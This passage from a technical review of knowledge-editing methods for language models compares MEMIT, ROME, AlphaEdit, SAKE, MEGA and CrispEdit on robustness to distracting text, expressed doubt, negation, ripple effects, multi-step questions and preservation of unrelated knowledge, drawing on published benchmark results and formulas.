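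Park and colleagues checked whether any extra text would do the same damage. In a separate test that scored only the first ten tokens, MEMIT succeeded 92.4% of the time after random sentences and 86.5% after sentences related to the old answer. When the sentence came as a user's message in a chat, the rates fell to 87.4% and 73.9%. Park and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models pay more attention to what users write. A related word alone did about as much harm as a full sentence.

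CoRE changes how MEMIT computes its keys and values. MEMIT averages over bland openings that start with words such as "The" or "Because", while CoRE uses openings made from the subject, the old answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

$$\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\big\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden vector at layer $\ell$ when the prompt follows opening $i$, $L$ is the number of layers in the sum, and $D$ is the length of each vector. The penalty grows when different openings lead to different internal states, which discourages a value that works after only some of them. CoRE's side effects were similar to MEMIT's. On Llama-3, specificity was 34.8% with CoRE and 34.7% with MEMIT, and CoRE's average on five general tests was half a point higher. On Mistral-7B, CoRE's average was half a point lower. Both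 methods left specificity on Llama-3 below the 48.1% measured before editing.

A high score after distracting text can also come from a broken model. Llama-3 edited with EMMET, another descendant of ROME and MEMIT, had a 78.0% success rate after sentences naming the old answer, far higher than with CoRE. But the edited model's average on the general tests had fallen from 49.9 to 7.4.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied where the old answer comes from when an edited model reverts to it. They placed one of three texts before the edit prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" After the Wikipedia summary, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reverted to the old answer in 72.5% of cases when edited with AlphaEdit and 52.8% when edited with MEMIT. Xie and colleagues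 built the test set from cases in which edited models had already reverted, so these rates don't show how common reversion is in general.

To study the mechanism, they ran the edited model with and without the extra text and moved single hidden vectors from one run to the other. In the early layers, at the subject's last token, the extra text weakened the new answer without strengthening the old one. In the later layers, certain attention heads then brought the old answer to the end of the prompt, where it became more probable than the new one. ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward weights but not attention weights, so an edit can succeed and still leave another route to the old answer intact.

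### Expressed doubt

Researchers commonly use two prompts to test whether an edit survives an objection. Both start with the question and the new answer. In the first, a speaker then objects that this can't be right, says the answer is clearly something else, and tells the model to rethink. In the second, the speaker is "pretty sure" of the old answer. This prompt also includes an apology, written as if the model had already agreed with the speaker, and then repeats the question.

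In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) took these prompts from earlier work and tested them on the first 150 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time. They measured how often the model gave the new answer when it always chose the most probable next token. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 33.3% on the first prompt and 14.0% on the second. Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question scored lower, at 4.0% and 3.3%, unsurprisingly given that the rest of the prompt contradicts the instruction.

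SAKE itself scored 98.7% on both. It leaves the weights alone and changes the model's last hidden vector, just before the model turns it into a prediction. For each edit, another language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the prompt. SAKE records the hidden vectors that lead to the old answer and those that lead to the new one, then fits a map from the first group to the second:

$$m(h)=\mu_t+A(h-\mu_s),\qquad A=\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}.$$

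The old-answer group has mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$, and the new-answer group has mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. In one dimension, $A$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the map shifts the vectors to center on the new mean and rescales their distances from it. In GPT-2 XL, the full map gave the new answer on 84.9% of rewordings, compared with 35.5% for a version that only shifted the vectors.

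SAKE applies the map only when a prompt lies within a set distance of the stored paraphrases, so it has the same trade-off as GRACE's radius. On Llama-2-7B, it scored higher than ROME on rewordings (82.0% to 68.2%) but lower on specificity (85.6% to 93.5%). It also needs the paraphrases and a separate map for every edit. Its edits hold up when a prompt raises doubt partly because the map pushes towards the new answer after the network has finished processing the objection. A negated prompt could fall within the same distance and get the same push, but Scialanga and colleagues did not test that.

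Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, repeated the test on 120 CounterFact edits with more methods:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, first prompt | GPT-2 XL, second prompt | Llama-2-7B, first prompt | Llama-2-7B, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17% | 3% | 1% | 66% |
| ROME | 36% | 7% | 3% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 25% | 3% | 12% | 54% |
| IKE | 6% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| SAKE | 99% | 99% | 92% | 96% |
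| MEGA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

MEGA extends SAKE by applying similar maps to attention in the middle and later layers, such as layers 15 to 40 in GPT-2 XL. Measurements after successful edits had found that most of the rise in the new answer's probability came from attention in those layers. MEGA handled rewordings better than SAKE, scoring 93% against 85% in GPT-2 XL, and did slightly better on specificity. However, its maps cover many layers, and the best range changed with the model and dataset. On Popular, a dataset of facts about well-known subjects, MEGA gave the new answer to only 82% of edit prompts in Llama-2-7B, compared with 99% for ROME.

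The first doubt prompt is a poor measure of whether a model has absorbed a fact. When Cao and colleagues set MEGA to steer only the attention outputs in layers 0 to 25, the model gave the new answer to 15.8% of ordinary edit prompts but scored 100% on the first doubt prompt. That prompt includes the new answer, so a model can pass by copying it, and Scialanga and colleagues had noted that the prompt often makes models repeat their input. The second prompt is harder to pass this way because it also includes the old answer, and the same settings scored 46.7% on it. Neither comparison shows how often an unedited model, if prompted in the same way, would give up a fact it learned in training.

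Changing the training data may produce more robust edits. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether implanted facts survive direct challenge and the model's own scrutiny. Prompting and locate-then-edit weight changes failed. Fine-tuning on many generated documents consistent with the new fact often succeeded, though facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle. This method takes more work than a two-second ROME edit because it requires generating the documents and training on them.

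### Negated prompts

Liu and colleagues compared editing to an adversarial attack in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* and based their criticism on two experiments. They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They counted an answer as a success only if every token matched the new object.

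One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". If the prompt ends in "is not", almost any other language is acceptable, so the score for "English" should be close to zero. Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, editing in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then testing the prompt without "not". The table shows how often Llama-3 gave the new object ("English" in this example) after MEMIT edits.

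| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The other editors had similar results. On CounterFact, all nine editors produced the new object for 66.9% to 76.7% of negated prompts in Llama-3. MEMIT did so for 72.2% in Qwen2.5.

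WikiCounterfact is the exception, with scores on negated prompts of only 4.2% to 8.2% across the nine editors in Llama-3. Liu and colleagues describe its scores as usually higher than those on other datasets, but their own tables show they are far lower. These low scores mean that the edited models usually wrote something other than the new object. But by the looser probability rule, MEMIT's edited model still preferred the new object to the old one on 80.3% of WikiCounterfact's negated prompts, even though "is not" should have reversed that preference. The experiments don't explain why this dataset differs.

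Adding negated facts as further edits did not help much. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to insert negated versions of 1,000 statements from the dataset published with ROME, then tested how well models detect false claims. Detection improved slightly on negated text but got worse on ordinary text in one of the benchmarks.

### Judging and choosing the new answer

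In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the edited model read a complete statement containing the new answer, such as one saying that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and replied "True" or "False" instead of producing the answer itself. In Qwen2.5, MEMIT's success on CounterFact was 93.4% when the model had to produce the answer and 37.3% when it had to judge the statement. In Llama-3 the drop was smaller, from 98.2% to 64.6%, and AlphaEdit reached 76.5%.

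The scoring makes these figures hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues left out items that the model judged true both before and after the edit, which removes some correct answers from the count. But the edited model should call every test statement true, so a model that always replied "True" would do very well. Something like this may have happened with EMMET on MQuAKE, where the edited Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to only 38.2% of edit prompts but judged 74.1% of the statements true.

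Asking the model to choose between two answers avoids that problem. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 zsRE facts and asked it to choose between its old answer and the new one. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer without being shown options but chooses the old one when shown both. They also put short passages before the question, some supporting the old answer and some the new.

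| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses it | Chooses it after a passage for the old answer | Chooses it after a passage for the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% |

The first column counts exact matches in free generation. The paper's appendix restricts some results to a subset of the items, so the first two columns may not cover exactly the same cases. Even so, the editors differ widely. With RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network that produces weight updates, the model wrote the new answer almost as often as with AlphaEdit. When the model had to choose, RLEdit and UltraEdit scored only slightly above the unedited model, and both scored below it in another of Gu and colleagues' comparisons.

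AlphaEdit largely passed this test, but it shifted the model's probabilities on unrelated questions more than the other two editors did, and scores on general benchmarks fell as edits accumulated. A passage supporting the old answer also overrode its edits almost completely. Retrieval did better in the last column, where an unedited model that had read a passage supporting the new answer chose that answer more often than the AlphaEdit model did without a passage. However, Gu and colleagues supplied a suitable passage every time, and a real search system would not always find one.

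They then edited the same facts twice more, as someone would after further changes of prime minister. In the second round they replaced each new answer with a false one, and in the third they restored it. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the current target 79.4% of the time after the first round and 56.6% after the second. Restoring the first-round answers raised this only to 56.8%.

### How much does the shortcut hypothesis explain?

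Liu and colleagues argue that an edit ties the subject directly to one answer, bypassing the words between them, because the editing objective rewards only that answer. If they are right, using "is not" instead of "is" in the edit or the test should make little difference. On three of the four datasets, it made much less difference than correct handling of negation would require.

A weakness with negation could produce the same result, and Liu and colleagues did not test unedited models on the negated prompts. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six unedited open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. They counted a model as right when it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the ordinary prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, with errors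 such as completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". On the negated prompts, Llama-3.1 scored 50.5% and Qwen2.5 scored 57.6%. Liu and colleagues edited models from both of these families.

Negation moved the balance of probability inside these models in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, but attention in the later layers often outweighed it. When Zhou and colleagues largely switched off that attention, Llama-3.1's score on negated prompts rose to 67.8%. They traced the problem to pre-training, which happens before any editing.

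The position of the edit adds to the problem because the key at "Darrieux" is the same with or without a later "not", so only the layers after the edit can take the negation into account. Giving "not" too little weight would also explain the reversed experiment, in which the model is edited to complete "is not" with "English". Gradient descent finds a value that makes "English" likely, and if the model underweights "not", the same value will often work after "is". Both results can therefore be explained without a meaningless, attack-like shortcut.

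The true-or-false results support the hypothesis better because they involve no negation, but they vary more than a single cause would suggest. On WikiCounterfact, where models edited with MEMIT rarely gave the new object after "is not", Llama-3 judged 60.9% of the new statements true and Qwen2.5 only 13.6%. AlphaEdit's success in Gu and colleagues' choice test also shows that an edit trained only to produce an answer can sometimes help a model recognise it.

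Researchers could test this directly with facts that the model already knew. They could give Llama-3 the same negated prompts before the edit and count how often it wrongly answered "French". If it did so about 70% of the time, MEMIT's 69.4% would mean that the edited fact behaved like one learned in training. A rate near zero would mean that the edit caused the failure.

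## Do the consequences of an edited fact follow?

An edit that holds when a user rewords the question or doubts the answer still covers only one fact. When the prime minister changes, the right answers to other questions change too.

| Link to the edited fact | Question | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Who is Britain's prime minister? | Andy Burnham |
| Reversed question | Which country's government does Andy Burnham lead? | The United Kingdom |
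| Two steps, edited fact first | Who is married to the British prime minister? | Burnham's wife, not Starmer's |
| Two steps, edited fact second | Who is prime minister of the country where Stonehenge stands? | Andy Burnham |
| Logical consequence | Is Keir Starmer still prime minister? | No |
| None | Who was prime minister in 2025? | Keir Starmer, as before |

The order of the steps matters. For the marriage question, the model must use the edited fact first and then a fact about Burnham. For the Stonehenge question, it must identify the country before it can use the edit.

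### Ripple effects

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes ripple effects and built a dataset, RippleEdits, to measure them. Its 4,000 edits come from the public database Wikidata. Half are recent facts, and the rest are invented changes, 1,000 of them about subjects with heavily read Wikipedia pages. Hand-written rules for 54 relations produce roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Some test aliases, two-step chains and logical consequences, while others test facts that should stay the same, such as who a person's sister is when the edit adds a brother.

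Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They kept only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. An answer counted as correct if any name for the right object appeared within 20 generated tokens. Average accuracy over the question types ranged from 38% to 66%. Aliases caused little trouble, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting, but other types did much worse. These are the averages for GPT-2 XL:

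| Question type | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Two steps, edited fact first | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Two steps, edited fact second | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Models got fewer of the consequences right when the edited fact was about a popular subject. With ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more related facts to update. Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact in the prompt worked better than ROME, by 29 points on average in LLaMA.

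Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 failures and found that the models had usually not reverted to the old answer. In LLaMA edited with ROME, only 20.5% of failures were reversions. In 45% the model wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text, so the edit had disturbed the related facts without updating them.

Scores on RippleEdits are hard to compare across methods, because each method's score covers only its own successful edits. When Park and Jo ran 100 of the popular edits, between 18 and 99 succeeded, depending on the model and method.

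### Multi-step questions

Scores were even lower on MQuAKE's chained questions. Zhong and colleagues applied the edits for one item at a time to GPT-J and counted the item as correct if the model correctly answered any of three wordings of the question. They scored the unedited model against the old answers.

| Editor (GPT-J) | Recalls the edited fact | Answers the multi-step question | Answers it with written reasoning |
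|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

On the real changes of office, ROME and MEMIT each reached 100% on recall and 0.3% on the multi-step questions.

Tests that apply the edits for many items at once were also flawed, because an edit for one item could change the right answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected this in their 3,000-item test set in September 2024. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) uses a version that leaves out the affected items. It also reports a stricter score that requires the model's whole chain of reasoning to match the correct one, since a model can reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

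### Why the second step fails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, looked for the cause inside GPT-J. After each layer, they converted the hidden vector at the last token of a two-step question into word probabilities, as if that layer were the final one. The unstated middle entity, which would be "United Kingdom" in the Stonehenge question, was most prominent in layers 15 to 17. The final answer peaked later, in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the middle entity in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less probable, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. A similar test on feed-forward outputs pointed to layers 17 to 21.

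This would explain why an edit can miss the second step. MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The Stonehenge question doesn't contain the words "United Kingdom", and the model identifies the country only in later layers. The edited matrices therefore never receive the key that triggers the edit, and the model retrieves the prime minister from layers that still hold the old fact.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, an editing method closely related to MEMIT. In one of their examples, the edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model answered correctly 64.3% of the time when the edited fact was the first step in answering the question ("the mayor of the capital city of Spain"), but only 2.9% of the time when it was the second ("the capital city of the country where Barcelona is located").

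RippleEdits does not show this gap. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% with the edited fact first and 37.7% with it second. The two studies used different models, editors and scoring rules, so it is unclear how general the gap is.

The repair that Zhang and colleagues built on this explanation provides better evidence for it. Their method, IFMET, makes the usual edit and then a second one in deeper layers, using a two-step prompt that ends in the edited fact. On part of MQuAKE, a model edited with PMET answered 15.9% of the multi-step questions correctly. Accuracy was 15.1% when the second edit used two-step prompts but stayed in the early layers, and 17.7% when it used ordinary prompts in the deeper layers. Using two-step prompts in the deeper layers raised it to 28.4%. However, the extra prompts came from MQuAKE's own facts, which may have made the test easier.

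In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to its answer. In an example from GPT-2 Large, the components that were active only in the two-step version of a question were mostly in the middle and late layers. Their method, MCircKE, fine-tunes only the parts of the model that contribute most to the multi-step answer. In GPT-J, it answered 59.3% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for CaKE, which trains on generated examples of multi-step reasoning, and 23.2% for ROME. In GPT-2 Large, updating the chosen connections gave a score of 67.7%, while updating the same number of random connections gave 15.1%.

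These are large gains, but Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits, and MCircKE uses information that an editor would not normally have. It finds the relevant parts of the model using a prompt that chains together the original facts behind the test item. Someone updating who the prime minister is can't list in advance every question that will depend on the change.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives its editors similar help by supplying the other edits in the same chain. On 200 MQuAKE items with Llama-3-8B, its method scored 9.4% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative. The test measured only whether the new answer was more probable than the old one.

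### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

If the second step fails because the edited subject never appears in the text, having the model write out the first step should help. Once the model has written "Stonehenge is in the United Kingdom", the edited layers process the word "Kingdom" and the edit can take effect.

Written reasoning did help GPT-J, but scores stayed low. ROME's score on MQuAKE's invented edits rose from 7.4% to 19.9%, and MEND's on the real changes rose from 16.0% to 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues separately tested questions that reach the edited fact late in the chain. PMET gave the new answer to 11.9% of these with written reasoning but only 6.5% without it, which was no better than the unedited model's 7.0%.

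Zhong and colleagues got better results with MeLLo, which combines written reasoning with retrieval. It stores the edits as text without changing the model's weights. The model splits the question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. MeLLo then fetches the most similar stored edit, and the model revises its draft if the edit contradicts it. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the invented items this way, almost twice ROME's best score, but this fell to 14.2% when the store held the edits for 3,000 items. With GPT-3.5 and the real changes, accuracy was 91.1% with one item's edits in the store and 85.5% with all 1,868.

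These models are old, and newer ones reason much better. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, from October 2026, argues that researchers have been testing for the wrong thing. It distinguishes two ways an edit could change the answer to a multi-step question. In direct generalization, the weight change itself makes the model produce the final answer immediately after the question. In compositional generalization, the edit only has to install one fact, which the model then combines with others using its existing reasoning skills.

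The paper's case against relying on direct generalization is mathematical. An editing objective specifies what the model should output after the edit prompt, but not how it should answer the Stonehenge question. Many different weight settings fit the edit perfectly but give different answers about Stonehenge, so something other than the objective must determine which answer the edited model gives. That can be a minor technical setting, such as a learning rate. When the researchers cut the learning rate in MEMIT's search for the new value from 0.5 to 0.01, the method outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a version with extra constraints designed to stop overfitting, on every measure they compared. Fitting the edit prompt therefore can't guarantee the right consequences, but the argument does not rule out a method that usually gets them right.

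To test compositional generalization, the researchers asked edited models multi-step questions as ordinary chat messages, with no instruction to reason. The edits were invented facts from the EVOKE dataset. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each reply from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact. The table shows the average grades, rescaled to be out of 100.

| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
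|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

After edits with ROME, 56.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's replies got full marks and 24.2% got zero, so the model tended to use the new fact either completely or not at all. In 81.3% of its correct replies, the model worked through the steps in order. In the others, it gave the answer directly or stated it first and explained it afterwards.

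ROME, a method from 2022, does far better here than it did on MQuAKE. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to reasoning, because the models, questions, prompt format and scoring all changed at once. The paper's direct test doesn't show this either, because it measures how often a model wrongly favours the edit's new object (30.2% of multi-step questions for ROME in Qwen3.5-9B). The unedited Qwen3.5-9B also reasoned in order in 75% of its correct replies, so the model tends to answer this way even without an edit. A clearer test would put the same questions to the same edited model with written reasoning allowed and then forbidden, and grade both sets of replies the same way.

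### Which consequences should follow?

All these scores depend on someone knowing what else should change after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows this. Editing a fact is a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have worked on it for decades without agreeing on a solution.

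One difficulty is that a new fact can be true in several different situations. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere. The right conclusion also depends on what the model has already learned and on how trustworthy the source is, and an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source.

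Some edits in the benchmarks can reasonably be followed through in more than one way. In the MQuAKE item that makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, the expected answer relies on Watt's employer still being the University of Glasgow. But Watt died in 1819, and WALL-E is a character from a 2008 film. A reader who took the edit seriously might conclude that this Watt worked at Pixar and answer "Emeryville", which the benchmark would mark as wrong. RippleEdits has a similar problem with family relations. Cohen and colleagues describe a rule that gives a person the same mother as a new sibling, but also an example in which adding a sibling for Prince should leave his mother unchanged. A score that accepts only one reasonable revision partly measures whether the model made the same arbitrary choice as the dataset.

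Edits that reflect real changes are easier to score because anyone can look up the related facts that the edit itself doesn't determine. For the edit that replaces Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham as prime minister, these include why Starmer left office and who joined the new cabinet.

Hase and colleagues avoided the problem by building a small world in which the right answer is always known. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that where a person studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. From these they generated a text of 204 million tokens and trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on it. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text, to serve as an ideal reasoner that updates its probabilities exactly as the evidence requires. For a person $s$, it calculates the probability of an occupation $o_d$ by adding up over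 every school $o_u$ the person may have attended:

$$p(o_d\mid s)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid o_u)\,p(o_u\mid s).$$

Suppose an edit makes the reasoner 95% sure that someone attended a school where 70% of former students are politicians, with the remaining 5% probability on a school where 10% are. The probability that this person is a politician is then $0.95\times0.7+0.05\times0.1=0.67$. If another job was more probable before the edit, the reasoner's best guess about the person's occupation may change, even though the edit was only about the school.

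They edited the transformer by fine-tuning its feed-forward output matrices with a rank-one update, a method that earlier work had found competitive with ROME. The edited model's answer always matched the reasoner's on the edit prompt itself. Some edits should also change the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation. On these questions, the model agreed with the reasoner 97% of the time before the edit and 1% afterwards. The average gap between their probabilities rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

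This is a clear failure on questions with undisputed answers, though it comes from one editing method and a very small model. The model was also logically inconsistent before the edit. The probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation should add up to one, but they were off by an average of 0.22 before the edit and 0.23 after. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better. Their test also requires a complete list of which facts depend on which, and no such list exists for the facts people would want to edit in a real model.

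## Can an edit leave the rest of the model unchanged?

An edit about the British prime minister should not change unrelated answers, such as the capital of Australia. ROME and MEMIT keep changes small only on average over many old keys, so the change for any one key can still be large. The later methods AlphaEdit and CrispEdit restrict the directions in which an edit can move the weights. Each comes with a mathematical argument that the rest of the model should change little.

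### How AlphaEdit works

An update to $W$ doesn't change the output for a key at right angles to every input direction the update acts on. *AlphaEdit* (2024) applies this by finding input directions that ordinary text barely uses and confining the update to them.

The method first takes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and records their keys at the layer it will edit. These keys form the columns of a matrix $K_0$. AlphaEdit then looks for directions $u$ with $K_0^\top u=0$, which means that no sampled key has any component along $u$. These directions make up the null space. To find them, it uses the smaller square matrix $K_0K_0^\top$, which gives the same answer because

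$$u^\top K_0K_0^\top u=\|K_0^\top u\|^2.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are at right angles to one another. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the sampled keys' squared components along its eigenvector's direction, so if an eigenvalue is zero, no sampled key has a component along that direction.

With the unused eigenvectors as the columns of $U_0$, the matrix $P=U_0U_0^\top$ is a projection. It removes everything from a vector except the part that lies in unused directions. A sampled key has no such part, so $PK_0=0$. AlphaEdit writes its update as $\Delta W=\tilde\Delta P$, and whatever $\tilde\Delta$ is,

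$$(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_0=WK_0+\tilde\Delta(PK_0)=WK_0.$$

The edited matrix therefore returns exactly the old value for every sampled key. MEMIT's penalty for errors on old memories is no longer necessary. AlphaEdit chooses $\tilde\Delta$ to fit the new keys and values, with penalties on the size of the update and on changes to earlier edits. For a single edit to a fresh model, with key $k$ and residual $r$, the solution is

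$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,(Pk)^\top}{1+\|Pk\|^2}.$$

Suppose keys have three components and the sampled keys use only the first two. Then $P$ keeps the third component and sets the others to zero. For an edit at $k=(1,1,2)$, $Pk=(0,0,2)$ and $\|Pk\|^2=4$. The table shows how much of the residual each key receives.

| Key | Share of the residual |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2), the edited key | 80% |
| (1, 1, 0), a sampled key | 0% |
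| (5, −3, 0), a weighted sum of sampled keys | 0% |
| (1, 1, 0.1) | 4% |
| (0, 3, 2) | 80% |

The edited key itself gets only 80% of the intended change, because the method penalizes large updates. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) shows that this share is $\beta=\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ depends on the key and the constraints. In this example, $\rho=\|Pk\|^2$. Among 500 zsRE edits, $\rho$ at the 95th percentile was 48.9 times its value at the 5th, so the undelivered share can vary widely between edits.

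A longer residual can make up for a low share, but only up to a point. Suppose the delivered change must have length at least 1 to alter the answer, and the undelivered part can be at most 0.5 long. With $\beta=0.8$, any residual length between 1.25 and 2.5 works. With $\beta=0.6$, no length works, because the residual would have to be at least 1.67 and at most 1.25. Liu, Gao and Wu address this by taking the constraint into account when choosing the new value, which AlphaEdit and MEMIT do not do.

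### What AlphaEdit's proof leaves out

The proof covers somewhat more than the sampled keys, since it also applies to any weighted sum of them, such as $(5,-3,0)$ in the table. But the real null space is approximate. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 components, and 100,000 keys will normally use every direction at least slightly. An exact projection would then forbid all edits. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below $10^{-2}$ as zero. With a cutoff of $t$, the equation $\Delta WK_0=0$ weakens to

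$$\|\Delta WK_0\|^2\le t\,\|\Delta W\|^2.$$

The permitted change now grows with the size of the update. Raising the cutoff gives the edit more room but weakens the protection.

The sample is also finite, so it may contain nothing like the key $(0,3,2)$ in the table. The projection would then not protect that key, which gets as much of the edit as the edited key does, even though it may belong to a different subject.

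Preserving a key does not guarantee that the model's answer stays the same. If the edit changes the layer's output at one token, attention in later layers can carry that change to the tokens that follow, even if the edited layer's output at those tokens is unchanged.

*AlphaEdit* tested how often Llama-3-8B gave the true answer about a neighbouring subject a higher probability than the new object. This fell from 89.5% of cases to 67.9% after 2,000 CounterFact edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 69.0%. The drop was smaller in GPT-J (83.4% to 75.7%) and in Qwen2.5-3B (84.0% to 80.0%). The edits were made in 20 batches of 100, so some of the damage may have built up from batch to batch. These results don't contradict the proof, because neighbouring subjects' keys need not lie among the directions it covers.

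Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models produced incoherent text, even though the models' probability scores matched the original paper's. They suspected that the text-generation code was faulty and replaced it. This largely fixed the unedited models' scores, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not determine whether the editing or a remaining fault was responsible.

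In Gemma-2-2B, most of the edits failed. The new object was more probable than the old one for only 45.3% of edit prompts, and the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits may have failed because Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward block's output. This step does not invalidate the preservation proof, because identical outputs remain identical after the same rescaling.

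### How CrispEdit works

AlphaEdit tries to keep a layer's outputs fixed, but some changes to those outputs hardly affect the model's predictions. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, therefore constrain the predictions instead. They write editing as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{edit}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(\mathcal{L}_{cap}(\theta),\mathcal{L}_{cap}(\theta_0)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

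$\theta_0$ is the original set of weights and $\theta$ is the edited set. $\mathcal{L}_{edit}$ is high when the model assigns low probability to the new answers. $\mathcal{L}_{cap}$ is the model's average loss on a reference set chosen to represent the abilities worth keeping. $d$ measures how much the edit has changed the model on that set, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For language models, the reference set is Wikipedia text.

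Checking the whole reference set after each training step would be slow, so CrispEdit estimates the effect of a weight change $\Delta\theta$ in advance. The usual estimate has a term proportional to the slope of the loss and another that depends on its curvature. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero and only the curvature matters. But developers rarely train large language models all the way to a minimum. CrispEdit avoids the problem by measuring change with a Bregman divergence. For one reference example with loss $\ell$, original output $f_0$ and edited output $f$, it is

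$$D=\ell(f)-\ell(f_0)-\langle\nabla\ell(f_0),\,f-f_0\rangle.$$

The last term is the change in loss predicted by a linear approximation at the original output. Subtracting it gives $D$ zero slope at the original weights, even if training stopped early. For the standard next-token loss, $D$ is a KL divergence between the original and edited predictions, similar to the term that limits drift in ROME. The constraint therefore limits how far the predictions move, but it does not directly limit the loss, because $D$ leaves out the linear part of the change.

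For a small change in the weights,

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top G\,\Delta\theta,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_i^\top H_iJ_i,$$

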